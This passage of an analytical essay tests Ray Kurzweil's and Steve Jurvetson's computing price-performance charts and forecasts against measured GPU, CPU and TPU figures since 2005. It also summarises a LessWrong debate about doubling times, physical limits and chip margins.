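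The same reader suggested that Intel's newest processors, with faster memory, might increase the advantage of processors on HPCG to about tenfold, which would cancel the roughly tenfold lead of graphics chips in peak FP64 speed per dollar. This is a rough estimate, not a test of two machines at known prices, but it shows why a graphics chip's price-performance can look far better on a data sheet than in a laboratory.

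Heat also keeps chips below their peak speed. Nvidia calculates peak speeds from the boost clock, a fast setting that Del Sozzo and colleagues say a chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats and slows down. Their data do not show whether the gap between the boost clock and the sustained clock has changed. AI Impacts' comparison of peak speeds with PassMark scores ended in 2017, before tensor units had much effect on the record.

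## The charts after 2005 and their forecasts compared with real hardware

Kurzweil published a new version of his long-run chart in 2024, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has extended the older one several times. The charts now end with AI chips that do 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Both men see an unbroken trend, but most measurements of processors and graphics chips show slower growth after 2005. Much of this disagreement comes from the points plotted on the charts.

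### Kurzweil's 2024 chart

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) plots the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023, in computations per second per 2023 dollar. This series is better than his 1999 list of notable machines because it includes only the record holders. It also starts with programmable computers and leaves out mechanical ones, though Kurzweil says rough figures for older devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

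Kurzweil describes the result as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, so the chart no longer shows the upward bend of the double exponential he predicted. This may be partly because the chart leaves out the slow early decades.

According to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), the appendix of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* lists the price-performance record holders from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e of 2023. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the book, notes that the last two entries are both TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which customers can only rent. Kurzweil therefore had to convert a rental price into a purchase price. This means multiplying the hourly rent by an assumed number of hours, so halving the assumed hours doubles the calculated price-performance.

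In a TED talk, Kurzweil said that a Google computer performs 130 billion calculations per second, according to notes headed *in the past 85 years, computing power has increased*. He evidently meant per dollar. Google's TPU v5e can do 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 197 trillion 16-bit ones, so 130 billion per dollar implies a price of about $3,000 if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or $1,500 if it counts 16-bit ones. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a LessWrong post, lists price estimates of $3,000 to $6,000. The chart's last point therefore almost certainly counts 8-bit operations.

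Kurzweil also mentioned a new Nvidia chip that does half a trillion calculations. Nvidia's B200 would match that figure, per second per dollar, if it cost $40,000 and he counted FP4 operations and the doubling from sparsity. In that case, most of the nearly fourfold gain over Google's chip came from using shorter numbers and skipping zeros.

Reports of the total gain also differ because they end with different chips. Kurzweil gave 75 quadrillion-fold in his talk, while The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* gives 20 quadrillion-fold in 80 years. The notes on the talk list the 1939 figure as 0.0000007 calculations per second per dollar, which is too low for either total. With 0.000007 instead, the gain is 19 quadrillion-fold to Google's chip and 71 quadrillion-fold to Nvidia's, so the notes probably contain an extra zero.

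### Jurvetson's versions

Jurvetson's post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) includes a copy of Kurzweil's chart, which Jurvetson later extended to 2016. Each dot shows the best price-performance at the time. Unlike Kurzweil in 2024, Jurvetson still describes the trend as a double exponential. He writes that the computing power $1,000 buys has doubled every two years over the century and every year for the past 30 years.

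The second claim doesn't fit Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil puts the gain between 1969 and 2016 at about 2.8 billion-fold, or 31.4 doublings. If 30 of those doublings came between 1986 and 2016, as the claim requires, the gain over the previous 17 years would be less than threefold. Even the slow growth that Nordhaus found for the 1970s was much faster than that.

In 2021 Jurvetson added Tesla's D1 and plotted it at 2022. Tesla built the chip for its own Dojo supercomputer, so its price, like that of Colossus, can only be an estimate. When readers asked why TPUs were missing, he replied that Google did not publish their cost or the speed of each chip. He added them using his own estimates, and later learned from Google that these were slightly too generous.

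Jurvetson's next version added two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, and coloured the dots by type of chip. Intel's processors drop out around 2009 and are replaced by Nvidia's graphics chips, followed by chips designed only for neural networks. Jurvetson treats the H100 as a transitional design because Nvidia optimised it for 8-bit arithmetic. The 2024 version ends with a prediction for 2026, based on moving a design by Mythic, which makes analogue computing chips, from an old manufacturing process to a newer one. Jurvetson has invested in Mythic.

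Jurvetson put the total gain at 10^19-fold in 2021 and 10^21-fold in 2024, which gives average doubling times of 1.9 and 1.8 years. The hundredfold difference is poor evidence of rapid recent progress, because he rounds to powers of ten and the last dot is a forecast.

### Doubling times from the charts' own points

Kurzweil's figures allow a rough test of whether growth slowed after 2005. He writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. If his comparison ends with the TPU v5e, the 2005 figure was about 11.6 million computations per second per dollar, in 2023 dollars.

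The table's 1985 figure comes from the formula in Kurzweil's 2005 book, assuming the formula uses dollars from about 2000. The 2008 figure, about 500 million FP32 operations per second per dollar, is from Our World in Data and is for Nvidia's GTX 280.

| Period | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2023 | 19 quadrillion times | 1.6 years |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion times | 1.5 years |
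| 1985–2005 | about 22,000 times | 1.4 years |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 times | 1.3 years |
| 2005–2008 | 44 times | 0.5 years |
| 2008–2023 | 250 times | 1.9 years |

The 75 quadrillion-fold gain from Kurzweil's talk instead implies that price-performance doubled about 56 times in 85 years, or every 18 months. The review *Will our children become cyborgs?* measured almost the same rate on the printed chart, counting 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18.4 months, after leaving out the first and last points.

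The chart's doubling time is slightly shorter for 2005–2023 than for 1985–2005, which is little sign of acceleration, and progress slowed after 2008. About 5.5 of the 13.5 doublings after 2005 happened in the first three years, as the record passed from ordinary processors to graphics chips. After that, price-performance doubled every 1.9 years, even though the last point uses 8-bit arithmetic. If the last point is instead AMD's RX 7600 of 2023, measured in FP32, the doubling time since 2008 is 2.1 years.

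Part of the 44-fold jump may come from a change in what the chart counts. If the 2005 point is a measured speed and the 2008 point is a theoretical peak, the real gain was smaller. The jump also applies only to programs that can run thousands of small calculations in parallel.

The switch from processors to graphics chips explains why Kurzweil's chart differs from the studies of graphics chips, whose data begin too late to include the switch, and from Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks, which cover only processors. A buyer who moved a program to a graphics card in 2008 escaped much of the slowdown in processors, but only if the program was suitable.

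The 1985–2005 figure is less reliable than the others because it mixes a fitted curve with a real machine. The period also starts near the bottom of a dip, which makes later growth look faster. The book review's author noticed that the record on the 2024 chart is nearly flat from 1978 to 1988, and that the trend took another five or six years to catch up.

### What $1,000 bought on the forecast dates

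Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check than his trend line because they give an amount and a date. In the 1999 book, he expected a $1,000 personal computer in 2009 to do about a trillion calculations per second.

Kurzweil's 2009 forecast of a trillion operations per second for $1,000 was far too high for a computer without a graphics card. His 2005 figure works out to about 16 billion in 2009 money. At the growth rate that Coyle and Hampton found for processors, that would have reached about 40 billion by 2009, or a twenty-fifth of the forecast. The forecast was close for a computer with a graphics card. At the GTX 280's price, $1,000 in 2008 bought about 0.7 trillion FP32 operations per second. Spending half the money on the computer's other parts would have reduced that to about a third of a trillion.

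His next dated forecast was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2020. The 2005 book has a lower estimate of 10^16, which it dates to 2023 on page 494, though a review on the website Fourmilab gives the date as about 2020. In early 2020, the cheapest hardware AI Impacts had found was still its 2017 card, at $0.03 per billion FP32 operations per second, so $1,000 bought 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second. The true number for $1,000 may be lower, since AI Impacts noted elsewhere that $0.03 is an underestimate.

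The table compares each forecast with peak speeds at launch prices or the shop prices of the time. The FP32 figures are the best available, except that the 2009 row uses the GTX 280. For 2020, the low-precision column assumes that tensor units tripled the number of operations per dollar. For 2023, it uses Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 consumer card whose tensor units, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post, can do 661 trillion FP8 operations per second.

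| Published | Date | Forecast for $1,000 | FP32 hardware | Shortfall in FP32 | Shortfall in low precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2009 | 10^12 | 7 × 10^11 | 1.4 times | not applicable |
| 1999 | 2020 | 2 × 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 600 times | about 200 times |
| 2001 | 2023 | 2 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^13 | 250 times | 50 times |
| 2005 | 2023 | 10^16 | 8 × 10^13 | 125 times | 25 times |

Adjusting for inflation reduces the shortfalls a little. Kurzweil's forecasts were in constant dollars, and $1,000 in 1999 was worth about $1,830 in 2023, so the 250-fold shortfall becomes about 140-fold. Another adjustment increases the shortfall. The 1999 forecast was for connection calculations in neural networks, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition. Chip makers count these as two operations, so the 2020 figure of 3.3 × 10^13 is only about 1.7 × 10^13 connection calculations.

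Kurzweil's own data lead to the same conclusion. At 130 billion computations per dollar, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023, which is 77 times less than he forecast in 2005. *Halfway to the Singularity* also puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. Kurzweil still writes in the 2024 book, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." He bases that claim on a wider set of trends, but hardware fell behind the forecast his earlier books relied on.

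Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of the computing a brain needs. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, his new book puts it at 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 estimate. By that standard, $1,000 of computing reached the brain's capacity in 2023, the year the 2005 book predicted. A commenter on the LessWrong post also thought the old estimate was too high, because it assumes that every connection does 200 useful calculations per second, when fewer than 10 may be more realistic. The lower estimate may be more accurate, but the 2005 forecast of how much computing a dollar would buy was still too high.

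Measured in FP32, $1,000 of hardware in 2026 still falls about a hundredfold short of the 10^16 operations per second forecast for 2023. If FP32 performance per dollar had kept improving at Epoch AI's best-value pace, $1,000 would have bought about 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second by 2026 at launch prices. Adjusting for cards selling at 44% above launch prices in October lowers that to about 1.1 × 10^14. AI Impacts' slower rate of improvement, which is based on selling prices, gives about 8 × 10^13.

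The gap is smaller at low precision. Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.3 × 10^14 FP4 operations per second for $1,000 at the price implied by Epoch AI's figures. Google's TPU v6e offers about 4 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, but only at Google's own cost. The RTX 4090 matched that at its launch price in 2022. Even if a 2026 consumer card doubled the RTX 4090's figure by using FP4, $1,000 would buy less than a tenth of 10^16.

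The gap between real hardware and the forecast curve has grown since 2023 because the curve keeps getting steeper. Kurzweil's 2005 formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 computations per second for $1,000 in 2026, about 1,000 times the FP32 estimate and 250 times the 8-bit figure. The body of the 2005 book was much more cautious. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, at least five years later than his formula gives. Reaching that level by 2032 from the 8-bit figure of 4 × 10^14 would still take about eight doublings in six years.

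Kurzweil's mid-century forecast is even harder to meet. He predicted that $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second around 2049. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects 10^15 or 10^16 in 2045 if price-performance doubles every 3.5 to 7.5 years, and at most 10^19 with Kurzweil's post-2005 doubling time of 1.3 years. Rising from 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023 to 10^26 in 2049 would require a doubling every eight months for 26 years.

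Kurzweil's other forecasts also tended to be late. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that LessWrong volunteers checked 172 of his 1999 claims about 2009 and judged 42% true and 46% false, with the rest too vague. Of 105 claims about 2019, they judged only 24% true. But many of the 2009 claims that were false in 2012 had come true by 2020. Most of these claims concern how people use technology, so the scores are weak evidence about price-performance.

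### The argument that newer machines will restore the trend

The LessWrong post makes the most direct case for still using the curve. Its author considered studies with doubling times of two to three years poor guides to the future because each covers a short period dominated by one kind of hardware, such as graphics chips. In Kurzweil's theory, every kind of hardware follows an S-curve, so a study of one kind will find growth slowing as the technology matures. Only a chart that covers several technologies can show the jumps between them.

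The author added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's original chart and judged that points from 1995 to 2023 were still essentially on the trend. The post's fit gave a current doubling time of 0.93 years. The author estimated that operations would become about ten times cheaper by 2030 under ordinary exponential growth, and about 1,000 times cheaper if they followed the curve. The author also argued that a plain exponential forecast of the next decade, made at any time in the past century, would have been too pessimistic.

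Jurvetson's charts rest on a similar argument. He considers the newest leading chip the fair one to count, because the relevant measure is the most computing a dollar can buy. Thousands of worse machines lie below his line, including everything from Intel over the past 15 years. When a new technology becomes the best, a series that follows the old one will show a slowdown that buyers can avoid by switching. He expects the trend to last another 20 years as analogue chips and other designs take over.

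The history after 2005 partly supports this argument. Processor indexes missed the large gain from moving work to graphics chips, and any series restricted to FP32 misses most of the gain from tensor units. The RTX 4090 can do eight times as many FP8 operations as FP32 ones. One would expect a fourfold gain from numbers a quarter as long, so the remaining factor of two comes from the specialised circuits.

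The shift to dedicated AI chips has not yet produced a second jump like the one around 2008. The LessWrong author argued in the comments that Google's TPUs were already leaping ahead of graphics chips in price-performance, and listed the TPU v5e at 83 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar. But the post's table labelled the FP32 speeds of the two consumer cards as FP8. The commenter who gave the RTX 4090's FP8 speed pointed out that the TPU's number was the peak of its matrix circuits, so it should be compared with the Nvidia card's tensor units. On that basis, the RTX 4090 gave about five times as many operations per dollar as the TPU. Epoch AI's later figures, which value Google's chips at cost, are more favorable to them.

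A post that relies on a single curve for a century also has to show that the curve fits recent years. The RX 7600 fell short of Kurzweil's formula for 2023 by a factor of more than 100. That gap is about seven doublings, but it is easy to overlook on a chart that covers more than 20 powers of ten.

A plain exponential predicts the growth in price-performance from 2005 to 2023 better than Kurzweil's double exponential does. His curve implies a doubling time of 1.3 years for 1985–2005. At that rate, price-performance would have grown about 17,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The actual gain on his 2024 chart was 11,200-fold, while the double exponential predicted 220,000-fold, about 20 times too much. The curve was also already four times too high in 2005, which accounts for the rest of the gap between its 2023 value and real hardware.

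Other commenters asked how the curve could produce a 1,000-fold gain in seven years. The author replied that the estimate was rough, since the equation was fitted by eye to Kurzweil's curve, and that a gain below 100-fold was unlikely. The post's doubling time of 0.93 years gives a gain of about 180-fold in seven years, and Kurzweil's formula, with its shrinking doubling time, gives about 260-fold.

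A commenter who had worked in AI and designed chips doubted that growth was still exponential. Using Wikipedia's list of computing prices, the commenter found that performance per dollar rose 100-fold between 1997 and 2003, again by 2012, and again by 2023, when the RX 7600 appeared. These increases took 6, 9 and 11 years, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years. Wikipedia's list has many errors, and a longer doubling time after 2012 would also be expected near the top of an S-curve. However, the lengthening does count against a curve that is supposed to steepen throughout.

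### Cheaper chips and the cost of running them

Several replies raised physical limits. One commenter cited Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and argued that thermal noise would in practice require more than 100 times that minimum. Transistors also cannot be smaller than atoms, and stacking them in layers doesn't make each one more efficient. The LessWrong author answered that price-performance depends on price as well as speed, and that mass production could make chips far cheaper even if they stopped getting faster.

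Falling hardware prices can lower the cost of computing only so far. Running a $300 card continuously at 150 watts for four years costs about $526 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so giving the card away would cut the total cost by just over a third. To lower the cost of computing by another factor of 100 to 1,000, chips would have to use far less energy per operation, which makes the physical limits relevant again.

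Another commenter thought that Nvidia's high profits hid much of the progress, and that performance per dollar would rise about tenfold if competition removed a margin of 80–90% of the selling price. Someone replied with figures from company accounts. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia had $61 billion in revenue and spent $17 billion making its products, so selling at cost would have cut its prices by a factor of about 3.6. The factor is 2.3 if costs include the $9 billion Nvidia spent on research, which the person replying considered necessary to keep the trend going.

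AMD earned only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023, so it had little room to cut the price of its RX 7600, the card that held the record on Wikipedia's list. High margins are also not new. Intel made an operating profit of $10 billion on $25 billion of revenue in 1997, when its Pentium Pro set the record on the same list, so some of the early prices behind such charts also included a large margin. Removing Nvidia's margin would give buyers a real but one-time gain and close less than a tenth of the gap between the RX 7600 and Kurzweil's curve.

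To return to Kurzweil's curve by 2030, price-performance would have to grow about 7,000-fold in four years from the 4 × 10^14 8-bit operations that $1,000 buys in 2026, doubling roughly every four months. Supporters of the curve can still hope for a technology that is not yet in use. One commenter observed that new kinds of hardware often come from ideas that engineers once dismissed as impractical, and suggested three candidates, including spintronics, which stores information in the spin of electrons. This argument is hard to refute in advance, and the jump to graphics chips shows that such changes can be large.
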